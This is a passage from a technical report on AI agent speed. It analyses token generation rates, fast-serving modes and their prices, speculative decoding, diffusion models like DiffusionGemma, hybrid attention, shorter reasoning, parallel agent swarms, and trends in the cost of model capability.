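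Tool time still limits the gain for a whole task. In the hypothetical 60-minute run with 20 minutes of tool time, a speed of 1,200 tokens per second would make generation 24 times as fast, cutting it from 40 minutes to less than two. The whole run would still take about 22 minutes, so the agent would finish only 2.8 times as fast.

OpenAI says Spark completes benchmark tasks in a fraction of the larger model's time. It calculated these times with much the same formula as the one for wall-clock time, instead of timing the runs. Such estimates can be far off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a simulated time of about 40 minutes per task for the model on OSWorld 2.0, with a score of 72.6%. Aggarwal and colleagues timed the model at 15 minutes, with a score of 75.0%. Their setup differed, but a gap this large is a good reason to prefer measured times. Artificial Analysis also calculates the task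 times on its website from tokens and speed, according to its *Benchmarking Methodology*.

### Paying for speed

Spark's speed comes partly from its chip and partly from its smaller size, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the size. Services that sell the same model at two speeds make a cleaner comparison. Willison recorded the terms of two of them, and OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a third:

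| Service | Start | Speed compared with standard | Price compared with standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Turbo | August 2025 | 4 times (40 instead of 10 tokens per second) | 2 times at first, then 4 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 fast mode | February 2026 | 2.5 times | 6 times, after a short discount |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | August 2026 | up to 14 times (750 tokens per second) | not announced |

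The companies reported all these figures themselves. Ultrafast is the most important of the three because it runs one of OpenAI's best models without shrinking it. The stated speedup implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens per second, similar to other large models. Most of the speedup probably comes from serving the model on Cerebras's wafers. Ultrafast is still a limited preview, and OpenAI says it will admit more customers as capacity grows.

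Anthropic could have made Opus 2.5 times as fast just by putting fewer requests on each chip. In the rack example above, going from 10,000 requests to about 2,000 would give this speedup but halve the rack's output, which doubles the cost per token. A sixfold price would then include a large premium for speed, which some customers may well pay. To match the 2024 market, Erdil assumed that the value of a token rises with the cube of its speed. Under that assumption, a token that arrives 2.5 times as fast is worth about 16 times as much.

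Fast mode is a worse deal for agents that spend a lot of time waiting. In the invented example, it would cut the writing from 40 minutes to 16 and the whole run from 60 minutes to 36. The customer would pay six times as much per token for a run that is 1.7 times as fast.

### Have frontier models become faster?

At the standard price, served models have apparently not become much faster since August 2024. The following table compares Straive's logs from that month with later measurements. The value for GPT-5 comes from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5 (high) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*. Straive divided the tokens by the total time, including the initial wait, so its figures should be compared with those that use the new definition of output speed.

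| Measured | Model | Tokens per second after the first token | Tokens per second over the whole request |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | – | 50–60 |
| August 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | – | over 70 |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5, high effort | 96 | – |
| Late 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 67 | 45 |
| Late 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 94 | – |
| Late 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 89 | – |

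OpenAI's leading model became slower by both definitions. The slowdown from GPT-4o to Astra is uncertain because Straive's staff sent different requests from those Artificial Analysis uses. Anthropic's models may have sped up a little. Claude Sonnet 5.5, the successor of 3.5 Sonnet, runs at 94 to 139 tokens per second depending on the effort setting, although these figures leave out the initial wait.

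Chips improved over the same period. A GB200 reads 8 TB per second from its memory, 2.4 times as much as an H100. If companies had kept the same models and batch sizes, the models should have run faster on the new chips.

Larger models probably offset part of the gain. In the November leaderboard, OpenAI's o3 from April 2025 runs at 158 tokens per second, GPT-5.3-Codex from February 2026 at 102 and Astra at 67. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview runs at 139, and the newer Gemini 4 Carbon at 89. Hugging Face (2024) counted GPT-4 Turbo among the slower models in May 2024, but even that model now reaches 107, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-4 Turbo*. Each company serves its old and new models side by side, presumably on similar chips, so the newer models seem to need more work per token.

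Among models with published sizes, a much larger model can now run at a similar speed to a smaller one. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 23 times as many as Llama 3.3 70B, but it uses only 49 billion of them for each token, while Llama uses all of its parameters. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* gives the larger model's speed as 78 tokens per second in August 2026, and the leaderboard gives Llama's as 89.

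Model size can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 also slowed down after its launch. It generated 122 tokens per second at launch in August 2025, as *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports, and 96 a few months later. In 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5* lists 75 at low effort and 85 at minimal effort, although the change of definition may account for some of the drop. OpenAI may have put more requests on each chip or moved the model to other hardware. Without knowing the companies' batch sizes, we can't tell how much of the gain went to larger models and how much to serving more customers.

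Longer contexts are a less likely cause of the flat series. Leading models now accept up to a million tokens, compared with 128,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, but the tests behind the older definition used prompts of a fixed length. Artificial Analysis did raise that length from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens in March 2026, which probably lowered the later figures somewhat. Very long inputs could affect agents' speed much more than this table shows.

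The top speed of any model on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard rose from 809 tokens per second in February 2026, for Mercury 2, to 1,581 in November, for Celeris-1. But Artificial Analysis gives Celeris-1 no intelligence score, so its speed is weak evidence about agents that do difficult work. Ultrafast is better evidence that agents can become faster, because it offers a leading model at roughly ten times the usual speed to customers with access.

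### What newer hardware could add

A new generation of chips doesn't always bring faster memory. NVIDIA's GB300 rack has 54% more memory than the GB200 rack and 50% more arithmetic speed, but the same memory bandwidth of 576 TB per second. It can hold more requests and longer inputs and process them faster, but a single agent would write text only slightly faster. Epoch AI expects the total memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips to keep growing about fourfold per year, but much of that growth comes from building more systems, which lets more agents run at once without making each one faster.

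More bandwidth per chip would help, though less than one might expect. With Epoch AI's corrections, a token for a single request takes 7.9 milliseconds, of which 2.9 are reading and 5 are fixed delay:

| Change to the GB200 rack | Tokens per second for a single request |
|---|---|
| None | 127 |
| Memory bandwidth doubled | 155 |
| Fixed delay halved | 185 |
| Both | 253 |
| Unlimited memory bandwidth | 200 |

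Doubling the bandwidth makes the request 1.2 times as fast, and halving the delay makes it 1.5 times as fast. Erdil's theory gives 1.3 and 1.5 for a very different model on older chips. The measured runs therefore support the idea that delay matters more than bandwidth near the top speed. The split between bandwidth and delay is rough, because Epoch AI's correction for bandwidth also includes some of the time chips spend exchanging data. Faster links between chips would shorten only part of the fixed delay. The rest comes from software, which providers can improve without buying new hardware.

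The makers of specialised systems plan to remove the limits on model size and quality before they promise higher speeds. In February 2026, OpenAI said it would bring larger models, longer contexts and image input to its ultra-fast family, and it has since put a larger model on Cerebras's wafers with Ultrafast. Taalas plans to store the weights of its next generation in 4 bits, which should reduce quality less than storing some weights in 3 bits did on its first chip.

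## Experiments with faster algorithms and architectures

Developers can also make agents faster without new chips by changing the software or the model so that the same text takes fewer forward passes, each pass takes less time at long contexts, or the agent needs less text. The largest speedup in the experiments below is about sevenfold, from a Google model that writes 256 tokens at a time, but this model makes noticeably more mistakes than the one it came from. Guessing tokens ahead and checking them keeps the quality, but mostly gives a speedup of 1.2 to 2 times once a chip serves many requests.

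### Guessing ahead and checking

Speculative decoding puts a chip's idle arithmetic units to work. Gschwind, in *AI*, an overview of how companies run language models, describes the usual version:

1. A small, fast draft model writes the next few tokens, for example four.
2. The main model reads all four in one forward pass and works out what it would have written at each position.
3. It keeps the guesses up to the first one it disagrees with, puts its own token there and discards the rest. If all four are right, the pass also yields a fifth token.
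4. The draft model continues from the new end of the text.

The main model determines every token, so the quality should stay the same. A pass over five tokens takes about as long as a pass over one because the chip spends most of either pass reading the weights.

Suppose the main model accepts each guess with probability a, and the draft is k tokens long. A pass always yields one token. It yields a second with probability a, a third with probability a², and so on, which adds up to:

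**expected tokens per pass = (1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)**

With a = 0.8 and k = 4, this is 0.672 ÷ 0.2, or about 3.4 tokens per pass. Longer drafts bring diminishing returns. A draft of eight tokens gives 4.3, and no draft, however long, gives more than 5.

The speedup is smaller than this because drafting takes time. If one pass of the draft model takes a fraction c of the main model's time, the speedup is the number of tokens per pass divided by 1 + k × c. *Speculative Decoding* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives c as about 12.5% for Llama 3 70B with a draft model of 1 billion parameters, and 37.5% for Qwen3 8B with one of 0.6 billion. The 3.4 tokens per pass in the example would make the Llama model 2.2 times as fast and the Qwen model only 1.3 times. The Qwen draft model has a fourteenth of the main model's parameters but 28 layers to the main model's 36, which probably explains why it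 isn't much faster.

Multi-token prediction avoids the separate draft model. Developers train small extra layers together with the main model to guess the tokens after the next one. The guesses become less accurate the further ahead they are. For GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, Liu and colleagues measured acceptance rates of 92% for the first guess, 68% for the second and 38% for the third. A constant 92% would give 3.5 tokens per pass, but the decline reduces this to 3 at most. The measured speedup on hard science questions was 1.3 to 1.8 times. Part of the problem is that the published model includes only the layers for the first guess, so the software has to reuse them for the others.

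Copying earlier text produces drafts with the least computation. The software finds an earlier passage that matches the last few tokens and predicts that the text will continue in the same way. Most of these predictions are wrong in ordinary text, but an agent that edits code often repeats long stretches of it. When the output closely resembled the prompt, copying achieved up to twice the speedup of EAGLE, a widely used method that adds a small trained drafting layer to a finished model.

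### Why large batches use up the gain

Guesses are nearly free only while the chip has arithmetic to spare. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpec*, estimate that an NVIDIA A100 can process about 256 tokens per pass before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. With drafts of four tokens, each request takes up five of these places instead of one. If the time per pass stays constant up to 256 tokens and then grows in proportion, the earlier example gives these speedups, not counting the time for drafting:

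| Requests at once | Tokens per pass to process | Time per pass, compared with no drafts | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 3.4 |
| 50 | 250 | 1 | 3.4 |
| 128 | 640 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 256 | 1,280 | 5 | 0.7 |

With 256 simultaneous requests, drafting slows all of them down, even though the main model accepts most of the guesses it reaches. This is because the chip checks five tokens per request but keeps an average of only 3.4.

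Measured speedups also fall as batch size grows, and they start falling at smaller batches. Liu and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on an H100 with vLLM. On school maths questions, EAGLE made the model 1.73 times as fast with one request and 1.21 times as fast with 128. In *Margins, Not Windows* (2026), the speedup from the newer EAGLE-3 on the same model and test started at 1.93 times but fell to 1.14 times with 16 requests.

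The results for agents are worse. Wang and colleagues tested a coding agent that used Qwen3 8B. EAGLE-3 made it more than 2.5 times as fast when the server handled one request at a time, but slower than ordinary generation when the server was allowed to handle more than 32 at once. The main model rejected 53% of EAGLE-3's guesses in this test, and 89% of the guesses from simple copying. These studies used different software settings and kinds of text, so we can't say at what batch size drafting stops being worthwhile, but we can't infer much about a busy server from a speedup measured with a single request.

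Better drafting can still raise the top speed. *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) has the draft model prepare its next guesses while the main model checks the previous ones. Llama 3.1 70B then generated text almost 5 times as fast as with ordinary generation and about 30% faster than with the best existing drafting software, with the largest gains at small batches. Other methods gain speed by sacrificing quality or using more computation. *Margins, Not Windows* also tests a method that accepts some guesses the main model would reject. With one request at a time, this raises the speedup on school maths from 1.93 to 2.43 times, but the text is no longer guaranteed to be as good as the main model's own.

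Checking several alternative continuations at once takes more computation. Liu and colleagues did this with Qwen3 8B, increasing the number of guesses per pass from 3 to 21. The speedup rose from 1.65x to 1.85x with a single request. With 64 requests, however, generation with 21 guesses was slower than it was without guessing, because the main model rejected more than 90% of the guesses.

### Writing 256 tokens at once

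A diffusion language model drops the left-to-right order within a block of text. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes the best-documented example, which Google DeepMind made by retraining its ordinary model Gemma 4 26B. Both versions have about 25 billion parameters and use 3.8 billion of them per token, so their sizes match almost exactly. vLLM's *DiffusionGemma* (2026) explains how the new version writes a block:

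1. It starts with 256 random tokens.
2. In one forward pass, it predicts a token for every position. Each position can draw on all the others, including later ones.
3. It keeps the predictions it is most confident about and replaces the rest with new random tokens.
4. It repeats this until its best guess for the block stops changing, which takes about 12 passes on average.
5. It saves the finished block and starts on the next one.

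Each pass produces about 20 new tokens on average. On an H100 serving one request, a pass takes 13.6 milliseconds, 2.8 times as long as a pass of ordinary Gemma 4. This gives 1,456 tokens per second, which is 7.1 times as fast as ordinary Gemma 4 (204) and 4.8 times as fast as Gemma 4 with multi-token prediction (303).

The second comparison is fairer, since anyone who wants speed would turn on multi-token prediction, but it is less certain. In the vLLM team's own test on an H100, DiffusionGemma generated 1,008 tokens per second, about 5 times the speed of ordinary generation but only 2.6 times that of multi-token prediction. Willison tried a version hosted by NVIDIA, which generated 2,409 tokens in 4.4 seconds, or about 550 per second including network delays.

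DiffusionGemma's quality is clearly lower. Google published results with and without reasoning for both models on seven tests of maths, science and coding. Averaging the scores and dividing the tokens per answer by the speed gives:

| Model | Average score | Tokens per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, with reasoning | 89.3 | 7,207 | 24 s |
| Gemma 4, without reasoning | 83.9 | 1,816 | 6.0 s |
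| DiffusionGemma, with reasoning | 80.8 | 4,001 | 2.7 s |
| DiffusionGemma, without reasoning | 72.6 | 829 | 0.5 s |

The Gemma 4 times assume multi-token prediction. When both models reason, DiffusionGemma answers about 9 times as fast as Gemma 4 and scores 8.5 points lower. But with its reasoning off, Gemma 4 scores 3 points higher than DiffusionGemma with reasoning and takes 2.2 times as long, so diffusion's advantage seems much smaller in this comparison.

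Most of the quality loss seems to come from writing tokens in parallel. DiffusionGemma can also write one token at a time with the same weights, and its average score then rises from 80.8 to 86.3. The retraining therefore accounts for about 3 of the 8.5 lost points and parallel writing for the rest. Within a pass, the model chooses each token independently of its choices at the other positions. If both "New York" and "Los Angeles" would fit, it can end up with "New Angeles". Later passes can repair such errors, but this takes time.

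The gap is large on tasks that require an agent to use tools. In simulated customer service for a shop, DiffusionGemma solved 71.5% of the cases and Gemma 4 solved 85.5%, so the faster model failed about twice as often. There is hardly any gap on easy questions. In Google's results, the two models scored 96.3% and 96.7% on school maths. *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (2026), an outside test, also found similar accuracy on school maths, factual questions and structured output, but it used only about 30 prompts for each task, so it could have missed moderate differences.

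The number of passes depends on how predictable the text is. DiffusionGemma needed about 9 per block for school maths and 17 for competitive programming. It sometimes needed only 2 or 3 to extract data into a fixed format or correct a short program. Agents write many tool calls in fixed formats and often copy existing code, so diffusion may suit these parts of their work better than it suits hard reasoning.

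Diffusion uses up a chip's spare computing capacity even faster than drafting does, because each request fills 256 token positions. At around 32 simultaneous requests, Gemma 4 with multi-token prediction starts to produce more total text than DiffusionGemma on the same chip. Google hadn't yet optimised its software for large batches, so this threshold may change. But in *DiffusionGemma*, O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) also expect diminishing returns and higher costs in busy data centres, and they recommend the model mainly for people who run it on their own machine.

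Among other diffusion models, both the speedup and the quality loss vary with the design. *Nemotron-Labs-TwoTower* (2026) kept 98.7% of an ordinary model's quality at 2.42 times its speed, but the test used the model before it was trained as an assistant. Good drafting software gives about the same speedup with one request and loses no quality. *PreDiff-LM* (2026) was slower than ordinary generation at the setting used for its main quality results. It generated 450 tokens per second, compared with 1,850 for an ordinary model with speculative decoding.

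Mercury 2, a commercial diffusion model, averages 86.4 on the same seven tests in Google's comparison, close to ordinary Gemma 4, and generates roughly 600 tokens per second. Its size and hardware are secret, so we can't tell how much of its speed comes from diffusion. Its average suggests that DiffusionGemma's lower scores aren't inherent to diffusion. Google attributes them partly to a short retraining phase and to starting from a model built for ordinary generation.

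### Reading less of a long context

Each layer of an ordinary model compares every new token with all the earlier ones. The cache holds two lists of numbers for each earlier token, its keys and values. The layer splits its attention among several "heads", each with its own comparison. In Llama 3 70B, the cache for one token of context takes up:

**80 layers × 8 sets of keys and values × 128 numbers × 2 bytes × 2 = 320 KiB**

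The last factor of 2 is there because the cache holds both keys and values. A context of 128,000 tokens therefore adds 42 GB to the data read for each new token.

Developers can reduce every factor that determines the size of the key-value cache. In Llama 3 70B, groups of eight heads already share one set of keys and values, which makes the cache one-eighth the size it would otherwise be. Gschwind also describes compressing the keys and values into fewer numbers, as DeepSeek's models do, and storing each number in fewer bits.

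Sparse attention reduces the number of tokens a layer attends to. The simplest version is a sliding window, in which a layer attends only to the most recent tokens, as some layers of DiffusionGemma do. Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size summary that the layer updates after every token, so the compute per token stays the same however long the context gets. Hybrid models combine such layers with a few that attend to the whole context.

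In an invented hybrid of Llama 3 70B, suppose one layer in four reads the whole context and the other three read only the last 1,024 tokens. At 128,000 tokens of context, the cache to be read shrinks from 42 GB to 11 GB per request. The weights stay at 140 GB, which the requests in a batch share:

| Requests at once | Reading per pass, ordinary model | Reading per pass, hybrid | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
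| 1 | 182 GB | 151 GB | 1.2 |
| 16 | 811 GB | 312 GB | 2.6 |
| 64 | 2,824 GB | 827 GB | 3.4 |

The ratio is an upper limit on the hybrid's speedup, since it leaves out arithmetic and the delay between chips. It is small for a single request because the weights make up most of the data. Even removing the cache entirely would raise it only to 1.3. This fits the limit study by Davies and colleagues, where top speed fell only modestly at long contexts.

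Changes to attention therefore help most on busy servers with long contexts, where drafting and diffusion help least. Agents usually run under these conditions, so a provider could use a hybrid to serve more agents per chip or to serve the same number faster.

However, a layer with a window or a fixed-size summary can lose details. An agent may need the exact wording of an error message from a hundred rounds ago, and a summary that keeps only the gist won't help. The remaining full layers can still retrieve the message, but there are fewer of them. Unlike a draft model, a new form of attention also changes the main model, so developers have to train or retrain it. Only tests on long tasks can then show whether the agent still remembers what it needs.

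### Shorter reasoning

An agent also finishes sooner if it thinks in fewer words. One way to achieve this is to charge for length in training. In reinforcement learning, the model tries many problems and receives a reward for each correct answer. Length-aware training subtracts a small amount for every token:

**reward = 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0, minus price × tokens**

With a penalty of 0.02 per thousand tokens, using another thousand tokens increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of success by more than 2 percentage points. A model trained this way should learn to stop early on easy problems and continue on hard ones.

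How much it could save depends on what the extra reasoning achieves. Google's results for DiffusionGemma with reasoning on and off give a rough idea:

| Test | Tokens without reasoning | Tokens with reasoning | Score without | Score with | Points per extra thousand tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 298 | 883 | 95.8 | 96.3 | 0.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,847 | 7,534 | 60.6 | 69.1 | 1.5 |
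| GPQA Diamond (science) | 726 | 5,647 | 64.6 | 73.2 | 1.7 |
| AIME 2026 (competition maths) | 1,309 | 6,445 | 50.8 | 69.1 | 3.6 |

On school maths, leaving out the reasoning saves two thirds of the tokens and lowers accuracy by only half a point. On competition maths, it saves 80% of the tokens but lowers accuracy by 18 points. At a penalty of 0.02, only the reasoning on competition maths would be worthwhile. These figures are averages over whole tests, however, and each test contains some problems on which reasoning helps a lot and others on which it doesn't help at all. A model that could distinguish between them would save more than one that applied the same setting to every problem.

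Google's retraining of DiffusionGemma rewarded good answers and cut the number of passes, which also led the model to write shorter answers. When it writes one token at a time, it uses 28% fewer tokens than Gemma 4 on the seven tests and scores 3 points lower. Google lists this brevity as a limitation because the model can no longer benefit from longer reasoning.

Cutting agents' reasoning too much can make them fail more tasks. In simulated airline customer service, Gemma 4 solved 76% of the cases with reasoning and 51% without. Too little reasoning can also add steps later, as it did for Gemini 3 Flash Preview on desktop tasks. A reward for agents should therefore penalize the time taken by the whole run, including tool calls, rather than the number of tokens in each reply.

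A more radical approach lets the model reason in internal vectors instead of words. After each forward pass, an ordinary model reduces its internal state, a list of thousands of numbers, to a single token. With a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, like DiffusionGemma's, a token carries at most 18 bits. A model that reasons in vectors feeds its internal state straight into the next pass, so each step can pass on much more information. It then writes its answer in words.

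DiffusionGemma does something similar on a small scale. It carries its full set of probabilities for every position from one pass to the next, instead of only the tokens it has picked. This preserves the information that two words were similarly likely, and the model needs fewer passes to settle on its output.

Reasoning in vectors saves time only if the model needs fewer steps, because each step still takes a full pass through the model and can't start until the previous one finishes. It also stops people from reading how the model arrived at an answer, which makes mistakes harder to find. Speculative decoding no longer works in its usual form during the reasoning, since the main model has no tokens to compare with the guesses. If speculative decoding would make a model twice as fast, reasoning in vectors has to halve the number of steps to match that speed.

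### Parallel reasoning and agent swarms

A model can make several attempts at the same time instead of thinking for longer. In the method Gschwind calls self-consistency, the system generates several answers and picks the most common one. If each attempt is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of three attempts is right 78% of the time. This takes three times the computation but only as long as the slowest attempt. It saves time when several short attempts together are as accurate as one long one. More attempts don't help if the model makes the same mistake every time.

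Splitting up the task itself can save more. The Chinese company Moonshot trained its model Kimi K2.5 to lead an "agent swarm", in which a lead agent decides what to delegate to subagents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) gives the reward for the lead agent:

**reward = task result + λ₁ × parallel work + λ₂ × finished subagents**

The task result measures whether the swarm solved the problem. The second term rewards the lead agent for finishing faster than it would have by working step by step. The third rewards it when every subagent it launched finishes its job, which discourages launching subagents just to appear to work in parallel. Early on, these two extra terms push the model to try parallel work, which it might otherwise never discover. Their weights, λ₁ and λ₂, shrink to zero during training so that the model can't later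 collect reward by splitting up work that doesn't need it.

This also means that by the end of training, a swarm that succeeds slowly earns the same reward as one that succeeds quickly, unless other limits on the run favour fast solutions. Moonshot hasn't published enough about its data and training for others to repeat the experiment, so nobody outside the company can check how much time the special reward saves.

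An independent test suggests that the training increased parallel work more than speed. *SwarmBench* had several models lead swarms and measured how much of the work ran in parallel and how much time this saved. Kimi K2.5 had the highest share of parallel work, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a slightly lower share, saved at least as much time. According to the study, the time saved depends on whether the lead agent avoids needless waiting and repeated work, not on how many subagents run at once. Kimi might do better in Moonshot's own harness, for which the company presumably trained it.

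Steps that depend on each other set a firm limit. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence and n subagents divide the rest equally, then:

**speedup = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)**

In the invented example from the beginning, the lead agent writes 30,000 of the 120,000 tokens itself, so s is 25%:

| Subagents | Longest chain of tokens | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60,000 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 40,000 | 3.0 |
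| 30 | 33,000 | 3.6 |
| Unlimited | 30,000 | 4.0 |

Going from 9 subagents to 30 makes the run only 1.2 times as fast. In practice, it could even make the run slower, because the lead agent has to write more instructions and read more reports. Debugging, for example, has a large s, meaning that much of the work must be done in sequence.

### Calling tools before the model asks

Speculative tool calls apply drafting to tool use. While the model is still writing, the harness predicts the model's next tool call and runs it. If the prediction is right, the result is ready as soon as the model makes the call, and if not, the harness discards it. This is safe for searching or reading files, but the harness can't undo an email or a payment, so it has to wait for the model to make those calls.

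The possible gain depends on how much of an agent's time goes to tools. *KARL* (2026), which trains agents to find information, timed 2,700 runs of an agent based on GPT-5.2. Before it began its final answer, the agent spent an average of 49 seconds generating text and 3 seconds on tools. Perfect guessing would have saved at most 6% of that time. Bai and colleagues measured tool shares of up to 37%, and hiding all the tool time at that share would make an agent 1.6 times as fast.

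Few runs will get near that limit, because the harness can only guess a call if it can predict the details, which often depend on earlier results. For instance, the harness can prepare the test environment while a coding agent finishes a change, but it can't run the tests until the change is written.

### Whether the gains multiply

Gains multiply when one method reduces the number of tokens and another reduces the time per token. Gemma 4 writes 1.8 times as many tokens per answer as DiffusionGemma, which writes them 4.9 times as fast, so DiffusionGemma finishes an answer 8.8 times as fast. This speedup applies only to generation. In the hypothetical 60-minute run with 20 minutes of tool time, it would cut the 40 minutes of writing to 4.5 and make the whole run 2.4 times as fast. The quality losses also add up, and an agent loses some of the time saved if it has to repeat failed work.

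Drafting and diffusion remove the same delay by producing several tokens per pass, so a 3-fold and a 7-fold speedup won't combine into a 21-fold one. Developers can still use them together by having a small diffusion model write the drafts. Google reports that researchers in San Diego did this on Google's chips and made generation 3.1 times as fast on average, and nearly 6 times as fast on some maths problems. The main model still checks every token, so this avoids DiffusionGemma's loss of quality, but the speedup is typical of good drafting.

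Speedups can also reduce each other's benefit in less obvious ways. Speculative tool calls save time by running tools while the model generates text, so they can save less when generation is faster. In the 60-minute run, perfect overlap could save up to 20 minutes. If generation first becomes ten times as fast, it takes only 4 minutes, so overlap can save at most 4. Smaller caches can similarly reduce the benefit of drafting. At long contexts, arithmetic units are idle while the cache is read, even in large batches, so they have spare capacity to check drafted tokens. A hybrid model reads less cache and so leaves less spare capacity.

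Drafting and parallel subagents draw on the same spare arithmetic capacity. Suppose a company runs 15 agents on one A100, which can process 256 tokens per pass before slowing down. With four-token drafts, the agents need 75 tokens per pass, and each runs 3.4 times as fast. If each agent instead splits its work among nine subagents, as in the example above, it finishes 3 times as fast. Multiplying the two speedups would give a speedup of about 10.

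But while the subagents are working, the chip serves 135 of them at once, and their drafts need 675 places. Each pass then takes 2.6 times as long, and drafting makes the subagents only 1.3 times as fast. The lead agents still get the full speedup while they work alone. Overall, the runs become about 7 times as fast instead of 10. If drafting stopped helping above 32 requests, as in the test by Wang and colleagues, the company would switch it off while the subagents run, and the runs would be about 6 times as fast.

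Software can match the amount of drafting to the spare computing capacity instead of switching drafting off. Wang and colleagues' method, AgentSpec, shortens the drafts as the batch grows and gives longer ones to requests whose text has been repetitive. It also copies guesses only from earlier steps of the same kind, so guesses for a tool call come from earlier tool calls and not from the agent's reasoning. The main model rejected 26% of these guesses, half the share it rejected with EAGLE-3. In the tests, agents ran faster with AgentSpec than with ordinary generation even in large batches, by up to a factor of 2.

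## Trends in efficiency, price and tokens per task

Experiments usually test one method at a time, while providers combine many methods with new chips and newly trained models. Trend studies measure the combined effect over several years. Most of them track prices, because past prices are easy to look up and few people recorded how long agents took on the same tasks in 2023. Several of these studies find that the price of reaching a given test score falls about tenfold per year. The leading models write text about as fast as they did in 2024, so agents aren't getting ten times faster every year.

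### Where the savings can go

The cost of a task is roughly the number of tokens multiplied by the price per token. Using fewer tokens shortens the run, but a lower price per token may not. In the invented 60-minute run, with 40 minutes of writing and 20 minutes of tool time, a tenfold saving could have very different effects:

| What changes | Writing | Whole run |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs a tenth of the tokens | 4 min | 24 min |
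| A model with a tenth of the parameters works just as well | 13 min | 33 min |
| Chips become ten times cheaper | 40 min | 60 min |
| Tokens become ten times cheaper and the developer uses ten times as many | 400 min | 420 min |

The second row uses Erdil's rule that the minimum time per token grows with the square root of model size. In the last row, the customer pays the same as before and waits seven hours.

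A provider can also cut costs by serving more requests on each chip, which makes every run longer. Or it can spend the savings on a larger model, which makes fewer mistakes but needs more time per token. We can't tell from the price alone which of these happened.

### Prices at a fixed level of performance

In 2025, Epoch AI tracked over time the price of the cheapest model that could match scores well-known models had reached on six benchmarks. GPT-4, for instance, scored 33% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond in March 2023 and cost $37.50 per million tokens. In December 2024, Microsoft's small model Phi 4 scored 53% at $0.12 per million, about a 300th of the price. A curve fitted to the record-low prices for GPT-4's score falls 40-fold per year. For other scores and tests, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold per year. The fastest declines came in the last year of the data, and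 Epoch AI was unsure whether they would continue.

A model with a low price per token can still be expensive to use if it needs many more tokens. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore multiplies each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used on a whole benchmark. Its main estimate includes only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. Between April 2024 and October 2025, the cost of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold per year on science questions and competition maths. The average decline was similar on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, but with only 19 models the data are also compatible with no decline. This uncertainty is serious because people mostly use agents for software.

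*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a newer study from Epoch AI, covers five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill. Costs have fallen by 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 (probably o3-mini, since the full o3 came out in April) could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for $0.30 per question. Within 18 months, GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004, a figure from *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026). That is a fall of about 80-fold per year, much faster than the average.

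The decline in costs also slows over time. In Epoch AI's data, costs at first fell by 66% per quarter, but two years later they fell by only 32% per quarter, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor*. The annual reduction therefore slowed from about 75-fold to 5-fold. On some tests, the cost stayed the same for a long time and then dropped suddenly.

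### Prices across the whole market

These studies follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates the change across all models on sale and finds a much slower decline. The November 2026 revision combines 21,024 listed prices with a capability score for each model, which Zhu estimated from 64 benchmarks. It then fits an equation of the kind that statisticians use for computers:

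**log of price per token = constant + β × capability + month effect**

The month effects give the change in price at constant capability. A typical value of β is 0.56, so a model one standard deviation more capable than another costs about 1.75 times as much. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the average capability of the models on sale rose by 1.46 standard deviations. If the price of capability had stayed the same, token prices would have risen 2.3-fold. They rose by about 11%, so a given capability became roughly half as expensive in 18 months. In Zhu's full calculation, where β changes over time, the price of a given capability fell by 40% per year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

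The result depends heavily on which months are included, because half of the decline happened in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. Starting in February instead of January lowers the rate of decline to 35% per year. Adding August 2026 raises it to 52%, but Zhu leaves August out because its prices come from a different source. Between January and July 2026, the index didn't fall.

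The four studies measure quite different things:

| Study | What became cheaper | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Tokens from the cheapest model with a given score | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run with a given score | 5- to 10-fold |
| Roodman | A question answered at a given level | 13-fold |
| Zhu | Tokens at a given capability, over all models | 1.7-fold |

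Zhu also followed the cheapest models above a fixed level of capability, which is closer to what the other studies do. These models' prices per token fell only 1.6- to 2.3-fold per year, depending on the level. Part of the remaining difference arises because Zhu's data don't cover the steep declines of 2023 and 2024. The number of tokens per question may explain some of the rest.

### How much of this is better algorithms

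Cheaper hardware and competition between providers can lower prices even if algorithms don't improve. To remove these effects, Gundlach and colleagues looked at freely downloadable models, whose prices should stay close to the cost of running them because any company can serve them. They then divided the trend by the fall in hardware prices. The remaining improvement was about 3-fold per year.

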